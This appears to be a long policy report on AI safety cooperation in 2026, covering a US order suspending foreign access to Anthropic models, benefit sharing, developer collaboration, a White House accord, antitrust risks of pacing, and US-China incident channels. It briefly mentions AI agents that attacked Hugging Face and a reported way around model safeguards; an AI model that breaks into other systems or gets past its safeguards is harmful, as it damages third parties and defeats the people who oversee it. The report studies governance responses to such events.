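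The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), it gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic believed the government had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and argued that the weakness was too minor to justify withdrawing a model from hundreds of millions of people. The company still shut off both models for everyone, because it could not reliably check each user's nationality in real time.

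Financial Express' *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's powerful AI models* points out that Indian companies had received early access only days before. Americans regained access first. According to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026), about 100 US organizations regained access to Mythos 5 in late June. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on June 30, after Anthropic agreed to look for and fix security risks in the models. Anthropic began restoring general access the next day.

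The suspension lasted less than three weeks and left Anthropic's other models running, so the direct harm was probably limited. But Anthropic wanted to keep serving its foreign customers and still had to stop within hours, which shows that a company cannot guarantee access on its own. A government that agreed to take part in exchange for access to a model would need a commitment from the US government as well as from the developer.

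The US order in June limiting foreign access to Anthropic's models is only a partial test of access under a safety agreement. The models were commercial services that the United States had not promised to other governments in exchange for restraint. *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access* (Dey, Dastin and Thomas, 2026) also reports that relations between the government and Anthropic had already broken down after the company refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. A treaty could require notice before a suspension and compensation afterward, but governments usually want an exception for national security, which was the reason Washington gave for the June order.

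### Dependence on the supplier

Losing access can leave a country worse off than never having had it. Suppose a country builds its hospitals and public offices around a foreign model. Access is worth 10 a year to it, and it would lose 30 from a sudden cutoff. It should accept access only if the chance of a cutoff is below 25%. If it keeps a backup system that reduces the loss to 5, it can accept a chance of up to about 67%.

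A supplier that wants other states to accept its offer therefore has a reason to help them keep a backup. Four months before the suspension, ECFR's *Reducing global imbalances in AI* (2026), a paper for the G7 group of rich democracies, called access to AI "fragile and reversible." It recommends binding access rights, clauses that guarantee continued service, and infrastructure that several countries govern together.

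Some states could go further and build their own models. The Paris Peace Forum's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) estimates that the United States has about 75% of the world's computing power for AI, China 15% and the European Union 5%. It argues that mid-sized states could still develop competitive models by pooling their computers, data and staff. A credible plan to do this would improve their bargaining position by giving them a better alternative if talks failed, but it could also add another competitor to the race.

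In *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025), who both later worked on the Oxford framework, doubt that the current approach will help poorer countries much. They expect the United States and China to use shared benefits to win allies and so strengthen their own power, much as they do with foreign aid. They also note that earlier promises to share benefits were mostly not kept. Poorer countries have supplied genetic material for medical research but usually haven't received the resulting benefits, such as products for use in a pandemic. The United Nations called for space exploration to benefit all humankind, but most of the gains did not reach poorer countries.

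These precedents give recipients good reason to ask for firm terms, though they don't show that every payment increases dependence. Cash or shares would leave recipients freer than access to a supplier's model would. Wiaterek and Snoeij want researchers to find out what poorer countries could bargain with. India was OpenAI's second-largest market in 2025, so it might be able to demand access to the technology behind the models as well as the models themselves. Rivalry between the United States and China could also help recipients get better offers, as long as both countries want their support.

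### New competitors

A supplier can make recipients less dependent on it by giving them models to run on their own computers, or the means to build models. But the supplier then cannot take the benefit back if recipients misuse it or break the agreement. Dennis and colleagues warn that shared resources could also bring new developers to the frontier, where competition may push everyone to test less. In Stafford and colleagues' model, helping a distant laggard catch up can draw it into the race. Atoms for Peace, the American program that shared civilian nuclear technology from the 1950s, may have helped nuclear weapons spread, according to *Sharing the AI Windfall*.

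Suppliers can limit this risk by choosing benefits that are hard to turn into a rival AI program. They could share tools for medicine or farming, or rent out computing power and check that nobody uses it to train a dangerous model. Cash also carries this risk, because a government can spend it on chips.

Sharing some benefits also makes the giver safer. AI that finds weaknesses in computer networks or detects new diseases could stop an attack or an outbreak before it crosses a border. Dennis and colleagues compare this with satellite tracking data, which the United States shares even with China to prevent collisions in space. Such offers are easier to believe because the giver has its own reason to keep them going. But that reason also makes them a weak incentive to sign, since the giver may not want to withhold them from a state that refuses.

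### Rewarding threats

If A pays B 17.5 to stop its program, other states may notice that having a dangerous program is profitable. A state with no interest in racing could spend 4 to start one and hope for a similar payment. If A then refused to pay, the new program might continue, and A would face more danger than before.

The party making the offer can also misuse it. Dennis and colleagues describe how a leading state could block technology that would otherwise have spread through trade, then offer to lift the restriction in exchange for concessions. Suppose trade in AI is worth 10 to a country and a restriction reduces this to zero. The leading state then offers access worth 4 if the country signs an agreement that costs it 2. The offer passes the first test of a side payment because the country gains 2 compared with staying out, but the country is still 8 worse off than before the restriction.

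Fixed rules would reduce both problems. States could agree in advance to pay every member according to its income or its costs of complying, as the Montreal Protocol's fund did for poorer countries that gave up ozone-depleting chemicals. They could also measure each member's gains from a date before any new restrictions took effect. A state would then get no extra money for starting a program, and a leader could not count lifting its own restriction as a payment.

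But a formula may offer too little to the states that matter most. In the opening example, B needs at least 10 to stop racing, even if complying costs it almost nothing. A fund could use the formula for most members and leave the leaders to bargain separately with the few states that already have advanced programs. To avoid encouraging other states to start programs, the fund would have to exclude from these talks any program that began after they were announced.

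## Which arrangements let competing developers share safety work?

Competing developers already share some safety work without paying one another to take part. They publish research, exchange warnings and have tested each other's models. Agreeing on how fast to develop AI is much harder, partly because American competition law treats a joint slowdown very differently from an exchange of threat data.

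### What developers share now

Publication is the simplest arrangement. A developer describes a safety method or a test in a paper, and any rival can use it without signing an agreement. The developer can leave out details that would also help others build more capable systems. But it can also stop publishing at any time, and a paper that appears months after a discovery is no help in an emergency.

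Some warnings are too sensitive to publish because attackers would read them. The Frontier Model Forum, a nonprofit that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft founded in 2023, gives its members a private channel for sharing them. In March 2025 the Forum announced that its members, which by then included Amazon and Meta, had signed an agreement to share information about weaknesses in their models, threats from people trying to misuse them, and new capabilities that could cause serious harm. A developer outside the Forum may stay exposed to a weakness that members already know about.

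By April 2026, members were also using the Forum to counter distillation. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China*, the three companies exchange information to detect copying that breaks their terms of use. They have both safety and commercial reasons to do this. A copy may lack the original's safeguards, and US officials estimate that unauthorized distillation costs American laboratories billions of dollars a year in profit. The exchange benefits all three companies, partly at the expense of their Chinese competitors.

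The Forum's AI Safety Fund pays outside researchers. The four founding companies and several philanthropists announced it in October 2023 with just over $10 million in funding, and the Forum took over managing it in 2025. The Alignment Project has since raised more than three times as much.

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on models the other already sold, with some of the usual safeguards relaxed. Both published the results that August under the title *Findings from a pilot Anthropic–OpenAI alignment evaluation exercise*.

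Anthropic found that OpenAI's o3 behaved as well as or better than its own models in most tests, but that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help with simulated misuse. OpenAI found that Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 were good at following a developer's instructions over a user's conflicting ones, but did worse than o3 at resisting jailbreaks. In one set of tests, the Claude models refused up to 70% of factual questions, while OpenAI's models answered more and made more mistakes.

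The exchange between Anthropic and OpenAI revealed few secrets, because neither company saw how the other trained its models. It also survived a commercial dispute that same summer, when Anthropic cut off OpenAI's ordinary access to Claude for allegedly breaking its terms of service but said it would keep access open for safety testing.

The companies called the exchange a pilot, and newer models have replaced all the ones they tested. Cooperation has widened since. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, said in September 2026 that the company had been working on safety with Google DeepMind and Anthropic for several weeks (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety*).

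The same three companies are planning a permanent standards body without government oversight, which they hope to launch by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026). Stan (2026) reports in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that they had first wanted federal oversight. Their model is FINRA, the body through which American stockbrokers regulate themselves. But the law requires most brokers to join FINRA, which can fine or expel them, and a government agency supervises it. A voluntary AI body would find it hard to discipline a developer that could leave.

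### The race to the top

Dario Amodei thinks competition can spread safety work as well as undermine it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes a "race to the top" in which a company publishes safety methods that rivals can adopt, and its good practices attract staff and customers until rivals feel they have to match them.

Amodei's main evidence comes from hiring. Many of the people Anthropic has recruited joined because of a particular practice, and he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. Once a few do, he writes, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect.

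This is one executive's account of his own company, and a company can be interested in a practice without adopting it. Safety frameworks are better evidence because anyone can check their dates. Anthropic published a policy in September 2023 that tied stronger safeguards to more dangerous capabilities. OpenAI published a similar framework that December, and Google DeepMind did so in May 2024. The British government was also asking companies for such policies at the time, so competition may not be the only reason they published them.

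Competition is likely to spread some safety practices, such as publishing test results, better than others, such as stopping risky training runs. Publishing takes little effort, and recruits and customers can see whether a company does it. They can't easily see whether it stopped a risky run, which might mean losing first place.

A more basic objection is that a company has the most influence when it leads, but its lead also makes its rivals hurry. Suppose each of Anthropic's rivals has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, and Anthropic's example cuts that to 8%. If the added competition then raised the risk by a quarter, it would return to 10%, and an increase of half would bring it to 12%.

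Amodei concedes the tension but replies that Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its lead for its mission, and that its record supports the strategy overall. Nobody can check that last claim directly, because it depends on how fast and how carefully the industry would have moved without Anthropic.

### Amodei's plan for pacing

In September 2026, Amodei also proposed limiting the speed of AI development, because AI had begun to speed up AI research and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face in July. He had seen little use for a pause in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behavior. Current models show such behavior, so he thinks an extra year or two of alignment research could greatly reduce the risk.

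Amodei's plan has three steps, and a company can take the first alone. The company would give a team of outside evaluators, from an organization such as METR, the kind of ongoing access employees have. These embedded evaluators would check that the company keeps its safety promises, report incidents, and help assess both its training process and its finished models. Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Anthropic committed to this step without waiting for its rivals, and by November it had begun working with embedded evaluators.

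Embedded evaluators could be the neutral party that checks whether rivals keep to an agreed pace. But an evaluator who worked at several companies would learn secrets from each, so the companies would need strict rules about what evaluators may repeat.

In the second step, frontier developers in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress. The law firm Holland & Knight explains how this might work. If a model showed a certain capability, such as breaking into software on its own at a given success rate, its developer would have to pass specified safety checks before continuing to develop or release it. Developers could also limit the computing power they use for training, the kinds of training runs they do, or their use of AI to improve AI.

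The third step is for the United States and other democracies to seek coordination with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify compliance.

In the November sequel, Amodei outlined a law that would put much of this into effect in the United States. It would require risk assessments, testing, auditing and embedded evaluators. It would also set speed limits on AI development to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors, and to pace frontier development more generally. Anthropic has taken first steps toward following these principles voluntarily.

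A law would bind all American developers, including those that did not want to slow down, without requiring them to make a deal with one another. But Congress would have to pass it, and the administration has preferred voluntary promises.

### The White House Accord

President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026. The companies are Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX, which owns xAI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of controls that each company promised to set up. The companies agreed on dates for these controls at a meeting with the administration on December 3, according to *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (CNA, 2026).

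| Layer | What each company promised | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models' capabilities and alignment, and keep them from hacking or entering other systems in unintended ways | Announce a process by December 31, 2026, and have minimum standards in place by January 31, 2027 |
| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that staff fix any problems | Form the team by December 31, 2026 |
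| External auditor or evaluator | Assess independently whether the controls work | Hire the auditor by December 31, 2026 |
| Board committee | Oversee the controls and receive reports from the team and the auditor | Aim to meet by January 31, 2027 |

The White House's four-point AI accord consists mostly of promises that each company carries out on its own. The text, quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), makes each company responsible for "developing its own technology safely." One clause commits the companies to shared work, requiring them to meet regularly to establish safety standards and best practices.

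Those meetings matter because the Accord, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out, names no common auditor and no single way of testing models. One company could therefore hire a demanding auditor and another a lenient one, and both would have kept their word. If the meetings produced a common test and the companies published their results, customers and rivals could compare them. Under the Accord, auditors report to a committee of the company's own board.

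The Accord creates no new legal requirements. Trump called it morally binding and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) reports that there is still no penalty for missing a deadline. The Accord also sets no limit on speed, and in Gan's model, safety requirements lose much of their benefit without such a limit.

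It still covers more companies than the planned standards body, including Meta and xAI, which have been less involved in joint safety work. The dates also make it easier to see who has kept a promise. Checking whether a company has hired an outside auditor by New Year's Day is much easier than checking whether it has "robust" controls.

### Threat data and pace under competition law

The Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. American courts judge most agreements between competitors by the "rule of reason," weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. But some agreements, such as those to fix prices or those whose only purpose is to limit output, are illegal whatever the reason for them. The law firm Holland & Knight warns that a court could treat an agreement to slow AI development as a limit on output.

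A safety motive may not protect an agreement between competitors from antitrust law. In 1978, the Supreme Court ruled against an engineers' society that had banned its members from competing on price. The society argued that cheap bids would lead to unsafe buildings, but the court held that the Sherman Act does not let competitors decide that competition itself is too dangerous.

Sharing technical warnings is much safer. In 2014, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which both enforce competition law, said in a joint statement that properly designed exchanges of cybersecurity threat information were unlikely to raise concerns. The statement covered information such as the digital signatures of an attack and ways to block it, which companies could share without revealing their prices, customers or plans.

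An analysis published by Mondaq applies the same reasoning to AI. Developers can probably share information about model weaknesses, malicious users, incidents and defenses. They take a larger legal risk if they discuss release dates, spending on training or the pace of development, because they compete on these.

Some safety standards fall in between. If three developers agree that every new model must pass a two-month test before release, the agreement adds a safety check but also delays their products. It would be easier to defend if the test took that long for technical reasons and each developer chose its own release date afterward.

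The National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which Congress first passed in 1984, gives joint research some protection under antitrust law. Courts must judge qualifying projects by the rule of reason. If the partners notify the government within 90 days of their agreement, a successful plaintiff can normally recover only the actual loss rather than triple that amount.

The Act's definition of joint research excludes most agreements that restrict the partners' other research. The Act could therefore cover a joint laboratory run by three developers to work on isolating AI agents, but it probably would not cover a promise to slow their separate work on new models. For this reason, Holland & Knight calls the protection partial.

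Companies can also describe a plan to the Justice Department and ask for a business review letter, in which the department says whether it currently intends to challenge the plan. In 2000, the department issued a letter clearing the Electric Power Research Institute's proposal for energy companies to exchange cybersecurity information. A letter may influence a court, but it does not stop a customer or a state government from suing.

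Amodei wanted more certainty than this. According to the Los Angeles Times article *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026), he wrote that the government need not join the companies' discussions but would have to issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations." OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied that the companies could start without waiting for an exemption.

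Competition officials showed little enthusiasm for a waiver. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said, "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging," meaning that established companies could use the two together to keep out newcomers. Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust work, was more welcoming and suggested that existing law left room for safety cooperation. He pointed to the 2014 statement and offered to meet any frontier laboratory with a concern. His department is considering new guidance.

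Most of the antitrust experts who responded to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also opposed an exemption, though many wanted guidance. One warned that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another doubted that competition agencies should weigh safety against competition, arguing that they lack both the authority and the expertise to do so.

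These answers offer reassurance about exchanging threat data, for which developers probably never needed a waiver, but little about pace. Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* (2026) reports that Ferguson also helps lead the government's Super Intelligence Force. His dual role could make guidance easier to coordinate with the Accord, but even friendly officials cannot protect developers from private lawsuits.

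### The Buist lawsuit

On September 18, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini filed one such lawsuit, *Buist v. Anthropic*, against OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. They accuse the companies of agreeing to improve their products more slowly, which would make the subscriptions less valuable. They want to represent individual American subscribers who have bought these services since September 12, the day Amodei's essay came out.

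Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, explains that the plaintiffs rely almost entirely on public statements. They treat Amodei's essay as an offer and the other executives' supportive replies as acceptance. They also cite Amodei's request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew they were taking a legal risk. This could discourage developers from discussing the law openly, since asking whether a plan is legal may give their opponents an argument against them.

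But supportive posts may not amount to an agreement. Competitors are generally free to watch one another and respond, as long as each makes its own decision. The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model set their pace this way. Real companies would struggle to do this without talking to each other, and the FTC has treated even an unanswered invitation to collude as unlawful.

The plaintiffs want triple damages. If 10 million subscribers pay $20 a month and the slowdown makes a year of service worth 10% less, they would lose $240 million and the companies would owe $720 million. Companies with billions in revenue could afford that. Arab 48's *دعوى أميركية تتهم عمالقة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالتواطؤ لإبطاء التطوير* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs also want the court to bar joint limits on the speed of development, computing power, training and release dates. That demand is a bigger threat to pacing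 than the damages.

Each company could still slow down for its own safety reasons. The plaintiffs accept that AI development needs to slow, but they call Amodei's proposal a "shortcut" that replaces each company's own responsibility with collective restraint, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*.

A company that slows down alone may not do so for long. In July, leading AI laboratories signed a statement acknowledging intense competitive pressure against slowing down alone. Holland & Knight notes that OpenAI paused some of its training and work on its next model after the Hugging Face attack. This shows that a company can pause on its own after an accident of its own, but it is weaker evidence that a company would pause to prevent one.

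No court has decided whether the companies made an illegal agreement. In November, a federal judge in California refused to let SpaceXAI separate itself from what appears to be the same case (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*).

### Is pacing a cartel?

Companies can profit from slowing down together even if their products are perfectly safe. Suppose two developers compete for market leadership. If both rush, each spends more money, but their chances stay equal. If they agree not to rush, their chances are still equal and each saves that money. The agreement is positive-sum for the developers, but their customers wait longer for better products. Outsiders can therefore learn very little from a company's willingness to sign about how dangerous its products are.

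*Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, published in The American Conservative, argues against pacing. According to the article, leading developers spend enormous sums to keep up with one another, and OpenAI's losses are growing. If they slowed down together, they could cut this spending without fear that a more ambitious competitor would overtake them. The article also argues that new safety rules would take up a larger share of a small company's budget than a large one's, and could be used against the freely downloadable models that compete with Anthropic's and OpenAI's products.

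Verification can also help a cartel. Cartels often collapse because members secretly break the rules, and evaluators inside every company would catch them. The American Conservative compares this to the railroads, which supported published freight rates because secret discounts were driving prices down. It also reports that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to be an evaluator, which gives Accenture a reason to keep its client happy.

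American carmakers set a worrying precedent in 1955, when they agreed to share their research on pollution controls. The Justice Department sued them in 1969, alleging that they had used this cooperation to delay installing the new equipment, since no company had to fear that a rival would install it first. The carmakers settled without admitting guilt. Sharing safety research can apparently weaken competition between companies to be safer.

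Competition also helped after the July attack, when Hugging Face had to use a freely available Chinese model. That model might not have been available if established developers had controlled which models could exist. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request for an antitrust exemption a ruse.

Supporters of pacing can accept that a slowdown would save developers money and still defend it. Customers lose something when a better model arrives late, but they would lose far more in a catastrophe. Competition usually makes companies serve customers better, but it does not protect people from a danger that nobody has to pay for. This hazard externality gives each company a reason to go faster than its customers would want.

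This reply justifies a slowdown only if the slowdown makes AI safer. An agreement that gave researchers an extra year would do little good if they learned nothing from it, and developers would have to show that they were using the time for safety work. The reply also doesn't justify letting the companies set the limit themselves. A public body could set it after hearing from customers and smaller developers, and remove it when the danger had passed.

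The form of the limit also affects whether a trailing developer can catch up. Suppose developer A has a capability of 10 and developer B has 6. If a rule lets each improve by 1 a year, A keeps its lead of 4, which is what a cartel led by A would want. If the rule stops everyone at 12 until they pass safety checks, B can catch up. A rule that applied only above 8 would leave smaller newcomers alone, although it would have to cover them once they became powerful enough to be dangerous.

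Developers can also legally lobby together for a speed limit that they could not safely agree on in private. Since 1961, the Supreme Court has protected companies that jointly ask the government for a law, even one that would hurt their competitors. This is a good reason to prefer Amodei's November proposal to a private pact, though lawmakers would still have to make sure that the companies did not write the rule for their own benefit.

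### The nuclear operators' institute

American nuclear power companies have shared safety work through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations since 1979, after learning how dangerous it was to keep problems to themselves. In September 1977, a valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators at first misread what was happening. They regained control, but nobody effectively warned other plants. Eighteen months later, a similar valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The operators made a similar mistake, and part of the reactor core melted.

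American nuclear power companies set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations nine months after the Three Mile Island accident. Every American nuclear plant operator belongs to it. Members report problems to the institute, which works out the causes and sends the lessons to the rest. Teams that include staff from other companies also inspect and rate each plant about every two years. *Hostages of Each Other* (Rees 1994) describes how the institute presents these ratings to the companies' chief executives when they are all together, so the head of a badly run plant has to face the others.

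Nuclear operators cooperate mainly because another serious accident could turn the public against every plant, including the best run. The title of Rees's book refers to this shared risk. Federal law also requires every operator to contribute if an accident costs more than the responsible company's insurance covers. The maximum contribution is now more than $150 million for each reactor an operator owns.

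Sharing the cost of accidents can encourage AI companies to check one another. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an accident at developer B would cause $9 billion in damage, and that developer A could spend $0.2 billion on a review that lowered the chance of the accident by 10 percentage points. If B alone had to pay for the damage, the review would save A nothing. If A, B and C had to pay $3 billion each, the review would save A $0.3 billion on average, which is more than it costs. But B would have less reason to be careful, because it would pay for only a third of the damage. This is less of a problem in nuclear power, since the company that has the accident also loses its reactor.

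Peer pressure was not always enough. The institute criticized the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. In 1987, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal regulator, shut the plant down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. The institute then sent the owner a scathing assessment of its management, and the company's top executives soon left. The institute had more influence because members knew that a regulator could close their plants and because insurers used the institute's ratings to help set premiums.

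The institute also keeps its reports confidential so that staff can admit mistakes without having them published in a newspaper or used in a lawsuit. In 1992, a federal appeals court allowed the regulator to withhold such reports from the public. Confidentiality makes people more candid, but it also prevents those who live near a plant from reading its rating.

Safety at American reactors improved after 1979. The average reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns in 1980 and fewer than one a year by the 2000s. The institute was not the only cause, because the regulator tightened its rules and operators gained experience over the same period. The institute also missed serious problems. In 2002, workers at Davis-Besse found that acid had eaten a large hole in the lid of the reactor vessel.

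AI developers have some of the same reasons to cooperate as nuclear operators, since a disaster at one could bring harsh rules or a public backlash for all of them. But the July attack did not lead to a bill for Anthropic or Google, and no American regulator can shut down a frontier developer as easily as the nuclear regulator can close a plant. The Accord's auditors have no authority to stop a company from training a model. Foreign developers are also outside the Accord, while the nuclear institute includes every operator in the country.

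Competition is the other large difference. When the institute began, most nuclear companies were regional monopolies with regulated prices, so a company could help another run its reactor better without losing customers. Many of them have since had to compete to sell electricity, and the institute has survived. But electricity is the same whichever plant it comes from, whereas an AI developer can win customers from a rival with a training method that makes its model more reliable.

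The institute is therefore a good precedent for developers sharing incident reports and reviewing one another's safety practices, but a poor one for pacing, because it never asked its members to agree on how much electricity to produce. Its reviews would also need to change for AI, because developers can replace their best models several times in the two years between plant inspections, and reviewers from a rival company might see methods worth copying. Evaluators embedded permanently at each company could avoid both problems if they did not work for its competitors.

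## Which arrangements let rival states share safety work?

The United States and China can share safety work only on terms that both choose to keep, because no regulator can stop a careless government the way the American nuclear regulator shut down the Peach Bottom power plant. Each country also has to judge for itself whether the other is keeping the terms. In autumn 2026 they agreed to talk about AI risks and to warn each other about serious incidents. In the same weeks, the United States made it harder for Chinese companies to get computing power.

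### What the two governments agreed

President Trump and Chinese leader Xi Jinping discussed an official AI dialogue in Beijing in May but did not formalize it. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York on September 20 and proposed a system for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. China's commerce ministry counts an exchange during that round of trade talks as the first AI dialogue, according to *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (Global Times, 2026).

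Trump and Xi met in Washington a few days later. *Urgent* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, lists two results on AI: a dialogue on risks and benefits, with another round in November, and a communication channel for AI incidents. The American version has the same content but uses a different name for the technology. According to Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, the White House said both sides had agreed to call it "super intelligence," but the Chinese announcement still calls it artificial intelligence. The two countries also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, according to Fortune's *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

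In a speech on November 10, Bessent also said he expected the United States and China to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release" in future talks, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik (*US, China Launch New AI Dialogue*, 2026). He did not say which tests either side would show the other.

On November 19, Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks contains this agreement. China's account is broader and vaguer. In the version quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026),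 Xi told Trump that the two countries should make sure AI "remains under human control," without mentioning weapons.

The difference matters because a commander can be involved in many ways. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech report, asks whether approving a whole operation would be enough or whether someone would have to confirm each strike. Bessent also said AI should not act on its own in "major" military actions, but TechRadar's *US government says Trump and Xi both believe humans should always be* notes that neither government has defined such actions or explained how anyone would check compliance. The understanding still goes further than the one Xi reached with President Biden in November 2024, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons.

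Trump announced "joint guardrails" on AI after the trip, but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details about what they would contain, when the two sides would negotiate them or how they would apply.

It is unclear whether the November round of the dialogue took place. *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report by Taiwan's United Daily News, said both governments had confirmed it for November 27, but neither appears to have announced a result by early December. Bessent had also said the two sides would advance the dialogue in Shenzhen, so some of it may have taken place there. Guo Shan, an economist at Hutong Research, told CNA in *Warm embrace, fragile truce* that AI safety talks had probably become less likely since a scandal over Nvidia chips allegedly diverted to China. She said Beijing could see that Washington was divided, and didn't know whom to talk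 to there.

The governments explain the dialogue differently. Bessent describes it as a way for two competitors to protect themselves from shared risks and avoid misunderstandings. He also warned against illusions about their differences, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*. China's foreign ministry calls it part of a stable relationship based on "respect, fairness, and reciprocity," and wants the United Nations to remain the main channel for governing AI, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). Trump told Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that he opposed "any form of globalist regulation." The two sides can run an incident channel without settling this disagreement over global governance, but a global standards body would be hard to build unless they settle it.

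### Warning a rival about an accident

An incident channel needs rules about when to use it, and the September announcements included none. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that one likely trigger would be an AI agent breaking into websites or other systems in the other country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

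A warning is useful only if the other side believes it. Suppose China finds an American AI agent in its power grid and thinks an accident and an attack are equally likely. If the United States warns China about 80% of its accidents before China discovers them, and an attacker would send such a warning only 10% of the time because it gives up surprise, a warning raises the chance that the intrusion is an accident from 50% to 89%. Without a warning, that chance falls to 18%. A message sent after China has found the agent is much weaker evidence, because an attacker with nothing left to hide would also call the intrusion an accident.

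A government can warn a rival only about accidents it knows of, so Triolo thinks both countries first need domestic rules requiring large AI companies to report serious incidents. A five-day delay like OpenAI's in July could be dangerous between two armed rivals, because the silence would look like evidence of an attack.

The reports need not reveal much about how a model works. Chen Jing, a Chinese technology researcher, suggested to Global Times that they describe an incident's nature and extent, who or what seems to have caused it, and the response, without disclosing the model itself or trade secrets. Chen also proposed practice notifications and joint reviews of past incidents. Practice would help officials reach each other in a crisis. According to Lim and Kok, US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts in 1999 after American planes bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade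 by mistake.

A state would cheat on such an arrangement mostly by staying silent about an accident. The other state may find out later, but it would then have to work out whether the government hid the accident or never knew about it.

### Chip controls in the same weeks

Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened its controls on advanced chips, effective November 19, the day Trump and Xi met. According to CNA, the rule requires licenses to ship such chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, but exempts companies headquartered in the United States. It is meant to stop Chinese companies from renting, in third countries, computing power they cannot buy at home. Less advanced chips remain available to Chinese companies, which can buy Nvidia's H200 under license, though Bessent said they had ordered few as they tried to build their own.

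China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures, and on December 4 the foreign ministry warned against a "technological iron curtain." News' *China warns against tech iron curtain of export controls* (2026) reports that the latest restrictions have slowed some Chinese models, that Alibaba is training its next model on its own chips, and that Beijing has proposed controls on exports of Chinese AI tools that can hack.

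The incident channel is as valuable to each side with the controls as without them, since an accident is just as harmful whoever has more chips. But China could use the channel to bargain for an end to the controls. Suppose the channel is worth 5 to China and ending the controls would be worth 20. China would then gain by walking away from the channel if that had more than a 25% chance of ending the controls. China could easily link the two because the dialogue runs through the trade talks. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that Xi has instead kept relations warm so far and promised more cooperation on AI, while his commerce ministry made the threats.

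Controls can also leave more time for safety work if they slow a rival that would otherwise have made the leader hurry, though the American rule does not require companies to use the time that way. But controls give Chinese companies a reason to hide where they get their computing power, which would make a later agreement harder to verify.

### Joint testing among allies

The closest thing to routine cooperation between states is a network of government bodies that test AI models. It first met in San Francisco in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, with ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States.

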